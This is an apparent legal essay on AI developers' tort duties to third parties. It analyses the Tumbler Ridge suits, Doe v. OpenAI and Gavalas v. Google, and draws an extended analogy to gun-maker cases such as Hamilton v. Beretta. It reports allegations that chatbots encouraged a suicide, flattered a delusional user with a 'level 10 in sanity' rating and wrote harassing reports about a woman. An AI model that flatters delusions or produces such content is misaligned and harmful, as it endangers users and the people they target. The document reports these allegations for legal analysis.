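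Many cases fall between OpenAI's position in Florida and the alleged human review in British Columbia, because software flagged something but no person acted on it. In Gavalas v. Google, a father says his son died by suicide after Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged him. He alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it, as Lior recounts. A company is usually taken to know what its employees learn at work, but courts have yet to settle when an automated flag counts as the company's knowledge. The 1,800 refusals that OpenAI cites in its defence raise the same question. If many came from the second account, the system was repeatedly registering a problem while OpenAI says it did not realise that a banned user had returned.

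### Does a duty based on knowledge reward a company for not looking?

The Tumbler Ridge suits show how the knowledge theory gives companies an incentive not to monitor users. If OpenAI had not run an investigations team, the plaintiffs would have no credible-threat finding to cite, and OpenAI could give the same answer in British Columbia as in Florida. A company could go further and encrypt conversations so that its staff cannot read them, which many users would welcome for good reasons.

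Lior recognises the danger but expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse, given how much evidence of serious harm already exists. That may be too hopeful, because wilful blindness usually means avoiding confirmation of something one already strongly suspects, and a company that never reviews conversations suspects no user in particular. To hold it liable, a court would need to impose a duty to look, which would require every provider to read the private conversations of millions of people. Lior also worries about that result, partly because governments could obtain whatever the companies collect.

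In practice the incentive is weaker than it sounds, because developers already watch for fraud, hacking and attempts to remove safeguards, and a company that stopped would look careless to customers and to any jury hearing a risk-creation claim. The rule would more likely affect what companies do after detection. They might let software close accounts without human review, or tell reviewers not to record whether they think a threat is credible. Either practice would reduce legal exposure but leave the public less safe than the process OpenAI reportedly had. A company can also avoid knowing anything about its users by publishing its model's weights.

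### Laws that would require a report

A legislature could avoid much of this by writing a reporting rule. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. British Columbia's attorney general has proposed amendments to Canada's Criminal Code to ensure "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", according to Sharma. That aim is broader than threat reporting and does not specify when a company would have to call the police. OpenAI's policy, published in April 2026, is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but a company can change such a policy whenever it likes.

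California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents. It targets catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, and developers losing control of their models. It would not normally require a developer to report a single user planning a school shooting.

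Older laws on online services come closer. American federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but expressly does not require them to search for it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely. It is debatable whether that rule covers chatbots. If it does, a finding like the one OpenAI's investigators allegedly made would probably trigger it, since suspicion is enough and the danger need not be immediate.

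Both laws base the duty to report on what the provider already knows. They specify when a company must report, and courts do not have to decide whether an account holder resembles a patient. But because the duty depends on existing knowledge, providers still have an incentive to avoid looking. A rule modelled on these laws would also do little about open-weight models. A company that hosts such a model for customers might learn of a threat and have to report it, but the developer that published the weights would have nothing to report.

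## Doe v. OpenAI: an account closed and then restored

At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI closed an account and told nobody. In Doe v. OpenAI, filed in April 2026, a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that the company closed a man's account over suspected weapons activity, restored it the next day, and left it open after she wrote to say that he was stalking her. Her case is a good test of the undertaking theory, under which a developer that starts to monitor or ban users must do so with reasonable care, because she can challenge both OpenAI's decision to restore the account and its failure to close it again.

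### What Doe alleges

The facts come from Doe's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and remain allegations. Doe has not seen the man's chat logs. She based her account on material he sent her and on his emails to OpenAI, on which he secretly copied her.

The user, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, spent months talking to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnea. The complaint says ChatGPT reinforced this belief and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". After Doe ended their relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of mock-clinical reports about her. One scored his integrity at 96 percent and hers at 26 percent. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

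On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeals. On 29 August it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored his access. Over the next few days he demanded compensation from OpenAI's safety team and sent it a link to a report that named Doe. He also called his access "a matter of life or death", and the team treated the issue as a login problem.

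Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November. She identified the man as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied from its support address the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying that the company was reviewing it. She heard nothing more. The man's messages became more threatening, and on 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him less than two weeks later, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state failed to transfer him in time, so on 8 April 2026 the court ordered his release.

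The complaint says a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but the emails it quotes do not show who reversed the ban or why. The conversations may also date from after the restoration. Doe knows of the two titles from a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks later, and another passage of the complaint treats them as signs that he got worse after the account was restored. The second title may not concern violence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a law blog, suggests that it refers to his theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus, and one of the files he listed for OpenAI is on that subject.

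The weapons flag could have been a false alarm. His files also covered aerosols and supposed mass asphyxiation, which a filter for chemical or biological weapons might well pick up. If so, OpenAI may have been right to dismiss the weapons concern when it lifted the ban, but missed the harassment. The complaint argues that the later bomb-threat charges proved the flag correct, but a court would judge the restoration by what OpenAI knew or should have known in August.

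Doe has stronger evidence about November because she has her email to OpenAI and the reply. She had also told OpenAI exactly who was in danger, while the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may struggle to show that it knew this. A warning from OpenAI would have added little to what she already knew about the user, so her stronger complaint is that OpenAI left his account open.

In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts and had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. This was OpenAI's first public response, and it did not address the account's restoration.

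### The order to keep the account closed

The day after suing, Doe asked for an emergency order. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked the court to make OpenAI cut the man off from all its products, check that he had not opened new accounts, and tell Doe if he tried to return. It also asked that OpenAI notify the police and other potential victims if it had reason to think he threatened them, and that it preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe. OpenAI's lawyers had already agreed to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones, but had not committed to giving warnings or contacting the police.

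Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Neither term required OpenAI to warn anyone. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

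A California judge deciding whether to grant such an order considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. These factors work on a sliding scale, so a plaintiff in grave danger can get the order with a weaker legal case. Doe's lawyers argued that she needed only a reasonable probability of winning. They submitted sworn declarations from Doe and another lawyer, and copies of the threats and the correspondence with OpenAI. The man had just won his release, while OpenAI stood to lose very little by keeping one suspended account closed.

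A judge could therefore doubt that OpenAI owed Doe a duty of care and still grant the order. The order also required OpenAI to keep the account closed from 13 April onward, whereas a negligence claim needs a duty that already existed in August or November 2025. Similarly, courts order banks to freeze customers' accounts without deciding that the banks were careless to open them.

The order helps Doe argue breach because it is good evidence that cutting off one known user is quick and easy. A court could not usefully make the same order against an open-weight developer.

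Ordering a company to revoke someone's access also raises a constitutional problem. At the hearing OpenAI cited Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. The Volokh Conspiracy, relying on a research assistant who followed the hearing, reports that OpenAI argued a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would be far too broad. The post also raises this concern. OpenAI may ban anyone it likes, but a court order is government action, and the man whose access was at issue was not a party and could not object. The objection is weaker against a three-week order about someone another court had recently committed, but it would matter a great deal if such orders became routine.

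No ruling on OpenAI's duty to Doe appears to have been reported since then. OpenAI is contesting duty in other cases. In September it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The San Francisco court could also answer the duty question in its coordinated proceeding for ChatGPT injury suits. The order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists at least five suits, all older than Doe's.

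### The rule on undertakings

Doe's complaint relies on negligent entrustment and on general negligence in how OpenAI designed, monitored and controlled ChatGPT. Restoring access to the account resembles entrustment. She does not plead a separate undertaking claim, but *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed later in the same court, lists "negligent undertaking" among its claims, as do the Tumbler Ridge complaints.

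California courts take the rule from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. Section 43 of the Third Restatement keeps the same structure. The defendant must have undertaken a service for someone, and must have had reason to see that the service would protect a third person. It must then have performed the service carelessly, and the third person must have suffered physical harm as a result. Even then the plaintiff loses unless at least one of these is also true:

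- **Increased risk.** The carelessness made the danger greater than it would have been without the service.
- **Reliance.** Someone relied on the defendant to do the job properly, and the harm followed from that.
- **A duty taken over.** The defendant had agreed to perform a duty that someone else owed to the victim.

Doe would have trouble before she reached the list. The usual defendant was doing work for someone else. For example, an insurer inspects a customer's factory and misses a hazard that injures a worker. OpenAI, however, checks accounts largely to enforce its own rules. Doe can point out that those rules forbid threats and harassment, which mostly hurt people other than the user, but a rule addressed to users is not obviously a promise to protect outsiders. The November reply is better evidence, because OpenAI told the person in danger that it was looking into her report.

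The requirement of physical harm may be a bigger obstacle for Doe, though not for the Tumbler Ridge families. She alleges panic attacks, severe distress, and damage to her reputation and business, but not that the man physically injured her. California sometimes allows claims for emotional distress alone. In Potter v. Firestone (1993), its Supreme Court said that a plaintiff can recover if the defendant had assumed a duty to her that extended to her emotional condition, or if the distress arose from the breach of some other duty. Doe would have to show that OpenAI assumed the first kind of duty in a support email, or prove that it breached a separate one.

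### Did restoring the account increase the risk?

Doe's most promising argument is that OpenAI increased the risk, but it depends on the baseline a court uses. OpenAI locked the man out on 28 August and restored his access on 29 August. Compared with the day before, the restoration made things worse. Under section 43, however, the test is whether the danger rose above what it would have been without the undertaking. If OpenAI had never monitored anyone, he would have had ChatGPT throughout, so a one-day ban left Doe no worse off than no ban.

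California's Supreme Court used the second comparison in Paz v. State of California (2000). A man injured at a dangerous road junction sued private firms over their delay in getting traffic signals installed. The firms won because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous than it already was. By that reasoning, most monitoring failures, including a missed flag or a banned user who regains access, do not increase the risk.

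Doe responds that the restoration itself changed the man. OpenAI had told someone with delusions of persecution that its accusation was wrong and that it was sorry, and the complaint alleges that this convinced him that he and ChatGPT were right and everyone else was wrong. Proving that would show that the danger was greater than it would have been without any monitoring. So far the evidence is thin. His emails after the restoration are angry and grandiose, but he had been grandiose for months, and the ban seems to have upset him at least as much as the apology encouraged him.

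Doe can avoid the comparison by dropping the undertaking theory and treating the restoration as an ordinary careless act, which is largely what her application does. It cites Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol (2001), in which an officer pulled a car over onto the central strip of a highway and a truck ran into it. The court held that the officer owed the passengers a duty of care because he had put them in that position. OpenAI can reply that it only put Doe back where she had been. But she had been in that position partly because ChatGPT was writing the reports, so OpenAI cannot claim it had no part in the earlier danger. This risk-creation theory gives Doe a more natural claim than the law of undertakings, and under it, the restoration is mainly evidence that OpenAI ran the service carelessly.

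Causation would still limit what she could recover. If OpenAI had closed the account in November, the man could not have used it to produce more reports. But he left his worst threats by voicemail and text, which did not require ChatGPT. He used ChatGPT to encode one menacing message in Base64, a common way of turning data into plain text, but many free tools do the same.

### Reliance and borrowed duties

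A lighthouse is the classic example of reliance, because captains steer by it and a light that fails without warning leaves them worse off than no light. In Indian Towing v. United States (1955), the US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but that once it did and ships came to depend on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn that it was out.

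Doe could not have relied on OpenAI in that way in August because she had not yet contacted it. If she put off going to the police or to court in November because OpenAI had said it was reviewing her report, that would be traditional reliance, but the complaint does not claim that she did. She also cannot use OpenAI's promise to the Canadian government to improve its handling of dangerous users, which her application quotes, because OpenAI made it in February 2026, after the threats.

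Barnes v. Yahoo (2009) involved a similar promise. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive promised her by telephone to personally make sure the responsible department dealt with them. Nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court held that section 230, the statute that protects online services from many claims over users' posts, barred her undertaking claim, but it let her pursue a claim based on the promise itself. OpenAI's reply to Doe was much vaguer, and a statement that a company is "carefully reviewing" a complaint may not promise any result. Section 230 may also matter less in her case, since ChatGPT wrote the reports.

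The hardest branch to prove is a duty taken over from someone else. It applies to a contractor who agrees to carry out an employer's duty to keep a workplace safe. It might also apply to a developer that sells a chatbot to a school and agrees to watch for threats on the school's behalf, because the school already owes its pupils a duty of care. OpenAI did not agree to perform anyone else's duty to Doe. The man had a duty not to threaten her, but OpenAI did not take on that duty for him, and American police generally owe no enforceable duty to protect a particular person. Strangers attacked by users of a public chatbot will nearly always be in the same position.

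### Does liability punish companies that monitor?

OpenAI flagged this user, reviewed him, and kept an address victims could write to. Those efforts produced most of the evidence against it, as its investigators' work did in the Tumbler Ridge case. If courts hold a company that monitors its users liable but not one that never did, other developers may monitor less.

Insurers made this argument after the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an insurer's liability for careless safety inspections in Nelson v. Union Wire Rope (1964), a case about a construction hoist that fell with workers aboard. They warned that such rulings would discourage inspections, and Illinois and several other states passed laws to protect them. The laws show that the argument can persuade legislators, but they are weaker evidence that inspections would have stopped, since an insurer saves money when its customers have fewer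 accidents.

AI developers also face lawsuits over privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who say that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that workers at outside companies read conversations without users' consent. A developer can reduce the risk of such lawsuits by being open about who reads what. The risk of missing a dangerous user is harder to reduce, and reading more conversations to find dangerous users will annoy more customers.

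One reply to the objection is that an undertaking covers only what the defendant took on. In Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill (2005), the California Supreme Court explained that a bar does not, by providing a security guard, undertake to protect customers against all violence. Likewise, a developer that screens for weapons has not undertaken to find stalkers. This reply is strong for the events of August, when the flag concerned weapons, but weak for those of November, when OpenAI accepted a report about stalking and said it was reviewing it.

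Another reply is that restoring access is an act, so a company can be liable for it without being liable for everything it fails to notice. A hypothetical comparison shows how much these distinctions matter. Two companies each have 100 users who will injure someone unless they lose access. One company never monitors, so all 100 keep access. The other bans 60 but carelessly restores 10 of them, so 50 end up with access. The table gives the number of victims whose claims could satisfy the duty requirement.

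| Rule | Never monitored | Monitored badly |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking, with the conditions enforced | 0 | Only victims who can show increased risk, reliance or a duty taken over |
| Undertaking, with the conditions dropped | 0 | 50 |
| Liability only for restoring access | 0 | 10 |
| Risk creation | 100 | 50 |

If courts dropped the conditions, the objection would be right, because the company that prevented half the injuries would face 50 claims and the other none. The conditions exist largely to avoid that result. Liability for restored accounts alone does less damage, but it gives companies a reason to refuse every appeal, which would hurt users wrongly flagged by a filter. Where false alarms greatly outnumber real threats, most decisions to restore an account will be correct. A court should therefore ask what the reviewer knew and whether the decision was reasonable. Those questions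 are warranted here because OpenAI reversed its decision without explanation one day after calling it final.

The risk-creation theory instead gives companies a reason to monitor. Both companies owe a duty of care because both supply the service, and the one that never monitored has more victims and a worse record to defend. A developer that publishes its weights would have a zero in every row except the one this theory relies on.

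## Hamilton v. Beretta: gun makers and their dealers

OpenAI allegedly knew about a particular dangerous user in each case, Tumbler Ridge and Doe's. The best-position theory would hold a company responsible even without such knowledge, because it could have prevented crimes by supervising its customers better. In 1999 victims of handgun violence made a version of this argument to a federal jury in New York, which found 15 gun makers negligent. Two years later the state's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty.

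### The claim that makers could have supervised their dealers

Gun makers mostly sell to distributors, who supply licensed dealers, who sell to the public. Criminals and minors get guns from this chain in several ways. In a straw purchase, for example, someone with a clean record buys a gun for a person who cannot lawfully own one. Criminals and minors also get guns at gun shows, or through licence holders who trade informally without a shop.

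According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the plaintiffs argued that gun makers already controlled how distributors priced, advertised and displayed guns, and could have closed many of these routes by contract. They said the makers could also have supplied only dealers who had a stocked shop, trained sales staff to recognise straw buyers, tracked guns electronically and limited multiple purchases. They also accused the makers of oversupplying states that had weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in New York.

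Relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 makers in January 1995, and seven plaintiffs went to trial against 25 of them. After four weeks, the jury found that 15 of the 25 had distributed their guns carelessly and that nine of those had helped cause the deaths of two plaintiffs' relatives. But it awarded damages only to Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, and to his mother. The jury put his losses at $3.95 million and hers at $50,000. Three makers had to pay, each in proportion to its share of the national handgun market. Taurus owed $272,000, Beretta $241,000 and American Arms $9,000, together about 13 percent of the total.

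The makers paid according to their market share because nobody had found the gun. The friend could not remember where he got it, though other evidence suggested that he bought it from the trunk of a car. New York had made an exception to its usual causation rules for DES, a drug that many companies sold in identical form and that injured people years later. Victims who could not identify the manufacturer could recover from each company according to its sales. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, let the plaintiffs use the same method for guns.

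Weinstein gave two main grounds for a duty. First, he held that manufacturers' unique ability to detect and guard against the risks of their products puts them in a "protective relationship" with potential victims. This is very close to the best-position theory. Second, he relied on the makers' authority over distributors and retailers, which let them control those businesses' conduct.

On appeal, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent two questions to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, because the answers depended on state law. It asked whether the makers owed the plaintiffs a duty of reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns and, if so, whether a court could divide liability by market share. In April 2001 the state court answered no to both. The Second Circuit applied the first answer that August in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001), and the plaintiffs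 lost their verdict.

### Why New York found no duty

The Court of Appeals began with the rule that a defendant usually has no duty to control other people, "even where as a practical matter defendant can exercise such control". It recognised exceptions where the defendant has actual control over the wrongdoer, as an employer or a parent does, or has a relationship with the victim that calls for protection, as a railway has with its passengers. Such relationships place the defendant "in the best position to protect against the risk of harm". Weinstein had inferred a relationship between the makers and the victims from the makers' ability to prevent harm. The Court of Appeals treated that ability as the reason certain relationships create duties, not as a substitute for a relationship. The makers had no control over the people who fired the guns, and could at most put pressure on the businesses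 that sold them.

Requiring a relationship also limits how many people can sue. In an earlier case, a landlord had left the door locks of a housing project broken, and an attacker dragged a passer-by off the street into the building. The landlord owed a duty to tenants, but not to the millions of people who use New York's sidewalks. The possible plaintiffs in Hamilton included thousands of victims of gun violence, and there were 7,402 handgun murders in the United States in 1998 alone. The court also worried about the number of possible defendants, since a general duty would cover makers whose sales practices had little to do with illegal guns.

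The court also objected that the makers were too remote from the crimes. A gun passes through at least a distributor and a retailer, and often through several later owners or a thief, before someone commits a crime with it. A man killed the husband of Katina Johnstone, one of the original plaintiffs, with a Smith & Wesson revolver that a burglar had stolen from its lawful owner two weeks earlier, so better supervision of dealers would not have prevented the killing. The court wanted evidence that the makers were a direct link in the causal chain and "realistically in a position to prevent the wrongs". Fox could not show that the gun used to shoot him had come from a source the makers could have influenced.

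The plaintiffs also had no proof that the precautions they proposed would have worked. They didn't show how much of the danger they faced came from carelessly distributed guns rather than from all the guns in society, and they offered no statistics linking any class of dealers to crime. The court saw that rules such as selling only through established shops would definitely have cut off many responsible dealers and their responsible customers, while the benefit was unproven.

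The plaintiffs' experts replied that makers could find the bad dealers from trace requests. When police recover a gun, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) may ask the maker which distributor bought it, then trace it from there to a dealer. But the ATF did not tell makers why it was asking or which dealer it identified. The plaintiffs' own law enforcement witnesses agreed that makers should not investigate trafficking themselves, because they might disrupt police operations and endanger undercover officers. The court was also reluctant to add a new duty when Congress had already set up licensing and background checks and politicians were still debating illegal sales.

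Some of these reasons are legal, and others concern missing evidence. The court accepted, by analogy with negligent entrustment, that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying distributors it knew, or had reason to know, were consistently feeding the illegal market. A footnote cited ATF figures for 1998 showing that 1.2 percent of dealers had sold over 57 percent of the crime guns traced to current dealers, but those dealers might have sold more guns overall or suffered more thefts. The court said that if investigators later identified a corrupt core of dealers, this "might alter the duty equation". Better data could answer the objections about proof and overbreadth, but it would not give a maker control over a shooter or reduce the number of potential victims.

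### Ileto v. Glock and City of Gary

Two courts reached the opposite result in 2003, on complaints that alleged much of what had been missing from the New York case. The disagreement is partly due to timing, because both courts were deciding whether to dismiss a case before trial and had to assume the allegations were true, whereas the New York court had a full trial record.

In August 1999 Buford Furrow, whom federal law barred from owning guns, wounded five people at a Jewish community centre in California and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. Ileto's mother and several children from the centre sued the gun companies. In *Ileto v. Glock Inc* (2003), the Ninth Circuit recounted their complaint's account of how Furrow got his Glock pistol. A police department in Washington State bought it and within a week found it too small for large hands. A local dealer arranged an exchange, and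 Glock's distributor let him pay for the new guns after he had sold the old ones. The dealer sold the pistol to an unlicensed "collector", who sold it at a gun show to another. Neither collector had to check a buyer's background, and the second allegedly sold the pistol to Furrow.

The plaintiffs alleged that Glock planned for such sales by encouraging police departments to trade in guns early. They also alleged that the ATF had told Glock which distributors' guns kept ending up with criminals, and that Glock continued to supply those distributors. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that these allegations were enough to establish a duty under California law. It distinguished Hamilton because the plaintiffs had alleged a direct link between Glock's practices and Furrow's purchase. It quoted the New York court's sentence about being in the best position, and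 concluded that Glock was in that position because it knew which channels supplied criminals and could have changed them.

The traced pistol is only part of the explanation, because the court also revived the claim against Norinco, the Chinese company whose gun killed Ileto, though nobody had traced that gun's path to Furrow. Unlike Fox, the plaintiffs could name the gun's maker, and they made the same general allegations about ATF warnings. But the court dismissed the claims against the makers of guns that Furrow had carried but not fired.

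The Ninth Circuit also treated the makers' own conduct as the wrong. It followed the Ohio Supreme Court, which had held in a suit by Cincinnati that the issue was whether gun makers had been careless in creating an illegal market, not whether they had to control third parties. A plaintiff needed no special relationship to make that claim. Under this risk-creation theory, a maker's duty comes from its own conduct, though its knowledge and its power over its distributors help to show that it acted carelessly.

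Ileto is a less secure precedent than Hamilton. The Ninth Circuit was predicting how California's Supreme Court would rule, and a dissent from its refusal to rehear the case argued that it should have asked that court instead. The Ninth Circuit (2009) later restated its holding as covering only the firearms that Furrow used. Congress had passed a statute in 2005 shielding gun companies from most such suits. The court upheld the dismissal of the case under that statute except against Norinco, which had no federal firearms licence, according to JURIST's *Ninth Circuit upholds dismissal of suit against gun maker for 1999 shooting* (2009).

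The city of Gary, Indiana, had stronger evidence about dealers. Its police sent undercover officers into gun shops in pairs. One told the clerk that he could not lawfully buy a gun, and the other then bought it for him in front of the same clerk. The city also counted 2,136 crime guns recovered between 1997 and 2000, of which 764 had come through dealers it was suing. The Indiana Supreme Court set out these facts in *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson Corp*, and they are close to the evidence about specific dealers that the New York court had asked for.

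Indiana's court found a duty without needing to weigh policy, because it had already held that anyone who has a gun must take reasonable care to keep it from people known to be dangerous. That duty applies to each maker, distributor and dealer while it has the gun. The defendants objected that they no longer controlled the guns when criminals used them, and that too many events had happened in between. The court treated this as an argument about causation, not duty, and a jury would normally decide causation.

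That approach let the case continue, but the court thought some of the obstacles to recovering damages might be impossible to overcome. It doubted that Gary could separate the costs of unlawful sales from those of lawful ones, and it rejected market-share liability, as New York had. But it said an injunction might still be available, since makers could at least stop doing business with the few local dealers known for unusually many illegal sales. The claim never went to trial. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Supreme Court declines to reopen Gary lawsuit against gun manufacturers* reports that the suit ended in 2026, after almost 27 years, under a state law that legislators had made retroactive to the day the city filed.

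Even in New York, judges have limited Hamilton to its facts in one case and extended it in another. An appeal court distinguished it in Williams v. Beemiller because the plaintiffs had alleged a connection between the defendants and the wrongdoers, according to the New York Appellate Digest. Another appeal decision, which Casemine reproduces, rejected a public nuisance claim against gun companies and held that the trace requests they received gave them too little information to support it. The Ninth Circuit had accepted an allegation that the same kind of information identified the distributors responsible. So whether a company must supervise others when it can has depended heavily on how much courts think it knows.

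None of these decisions imposed a duty just because the defendant was able to prevent harm. The best-position theory failed in New York. Plaintiffs succeeded in Ileto and Gary, but in Ileto they alleged that the makers had built an illegal market and ignored warnings about it, and in Gary the duty came from keeping a gun.

### Could a maker really control its dealers?

In March 2000, between the Hamilton verdict and the appeal ruling, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government and several states and cities to do much of what the plaintiffs had proposed. In return, the governments agreed to drop their suits against it. The federal housing department's summary, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, lists the main terms. The company would sell only through authorised dealers and distributors, who had to follow a code of conduct. Dealers would refuse straw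 buyers, and would sell at gun shows only if every seller there used background checks. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home but would wait 14 days for the rest. If criminals used a disproportionate number of guns from one dealer within three years of sale, the company would act against the dealer and might stop supplying it.

The agreement also addressed the information problem that troubled the New York court. Under the text published by the Treasury Department and HUD (2000), dealers themselves would send the maker a monthly list of ATF trace requests, with each gun's serial number and date of sale. The ATF could tell a dealer to withhold an entry for investigative reasons, which would protect undercover work. When the maker learned of a dealer's violation, it had to either stop supplying the dealer at once or ask for an explanation within seven business days, give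 the dealer 15 days to reply, and suspend supplies if it found a breach.

It was therefore possible to design a system for supervising dealers, and some of that supervision was already routine. The gun-rights writer David Kopel wrote that Smith & Wesson already sold only through authorised dealers, but that many smaller makers could not afford such a system (*Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I*). The company said the agreement mostly codified what it already did, according to *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) by the Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control and concluded that the deal was a sham. If the company was right, the agreement is good evidence that a large maker could manage its dealers, but it does little to show that doing so would reduce crime.

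It also badly damaged the company's business. Gun owners organised a boycott, and many retailers and at least one major wholesaler said they would drop the brand rather than accept the conditions, as Reason's *Gun Dealers* reported. Sales fell by 40 percent and the company closed two factories, according to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*. Its British owner sold it in 2001 for a fraction of what it had paid, the new owners repudiated the terms, and the Bush administration did not enforce them.

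The boycott shows how hard it was for one company to act alone, since dealers and customers could switch to brands with no such rules. A legal duty on every maker would have removed much of that disadvantage. The company never carried out the precautions for long enough for anyone to learn whether they worked.

Gary tried to use the agreement to show that safer distribution was feasible. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld its removal from the complaint, partly because courts restrict the use of settlements as evidence of fault, but left open whether a jury could see it. AI developers' records of banned accounts would not usually face that objection, and they would show that revoking access is feasible, since the companies do it every day.

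### Ordinary sales and section 19, comment h

The Restatement (Third) would have given the New York court a different starting point. Its section 19 covers conduct that opens the way to someone else's wrong, and Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* that this section has a large effect when combined with sections 37 and 34. Section 37 limits the no-duty rule to people who did not create the risk, so a gun maker that added to the risk owes ordinary care. Under section 34, a criminal's intervention defeats the claim only if the resulting harm was outside the risks that made the maker careless. Juries then decide questions that judges once used to dismiss cases, and they can divide the damages between the maker and the criminal.

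Goldberg and Zipursky think this misdescribes American law. As they read it, the Restatement could make a man who co-signs a car loan for a friend with a violent temper liable for the friend's road rage, and a website liable when one user robs another at a meeting arranged through its listings. They cite decisions that reach the opposite result, including one that dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. They accept that courts sometimes hold people liable for enabling a wrong, but only on a limited set of grounds.

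Comment h, which deals with the best-known of these difficulties, allows courts to rule that ordinary sales of cars and guns carry no duty, so that juries do not end up judging the trade itself. It reaches the same result as Hamilton for a different reason. The makers in Hamilton won largely because they had no duty to control other people, whereas a seller under comment h has helped create the risk but still escapes liability for reasons of policy.

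The difference matters because a policy exemption should apply only where the reasons for it do. A sale to a buyer who has just told the dealer that he cannot lawfully own a gun is not an ordinary sale to a stranger, and a jury could judge it without judging the whole gun trade. City of Gary fits this distinction because the Indiana court let the claims about unlawful sales proceed, even though it said that crime is not the natural and probable consequence of a lawful handgun sale.

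### Hamilton's reasons applied to an API developer

An API developer that serves users directly has a weak argument that it is too remote from the harm. No wholesaler, retailer or burglar stands between it and the user, and it can use its logs to trace which model gave which answer to whom. A victim in Fox's position could identify the company and read what it had supplied. Remoteness partly returns as a problem when people reach a model through another company's app, because the developer may know the business that holds the account but not that business's customers, much as a gun maker knows its distributors. The developer can still cut the business off, so New York's concession about corrupt distributors would apply well to a developer that kept serving an app it knew criminals were using on a large scale.

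The objection about lack of information is even weaker when applied to an API developer. A gun maker received limited data from an agency that did not share its results, and it risked interfering with the police if it looked further. An API developer holds the usage records itself and can examine them without interfering with an investigation. Privacy law and users' expectations limit how it should examine them, but those limits bear more on what counts as reasonable care than on whether the developer can learn of misuse.

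Revoking a user's access also avoids much of the overbreadth that troubled the New York court. The precautions in Hamilton would have excluded whole categories of dealers because the plaintiffs had not identified the bad ones, whereas a developer can close one account without affecting other users. It will still sometimes ban a novelist or a security researcher by mistake. A rule requiring bans would be overbroad if it applied after every automated flag, but not if it applied only when staff had good evidence against a particular user.

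It is harder to prove that the precaution would have worked. A log can show that the model helped a user plan an attack, but not what the user would have done after losing access. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and the man in Doe's case made his worst threats by voicemail and text. In Hamilton, Weinstein had estimated that careless distribution accounted for about 33 percent of the risk, and the Court of Appeals pointed out that Fox's gun had therefore quite possibly come from somewhere else. Similarly, evidence that bans stop a third of violent users would not show that a ban would probably have stopped a particular user. Plaintiffs would need details from the logs, such as evidence that the user repeatedly sought help that was not easily available elsewhere.

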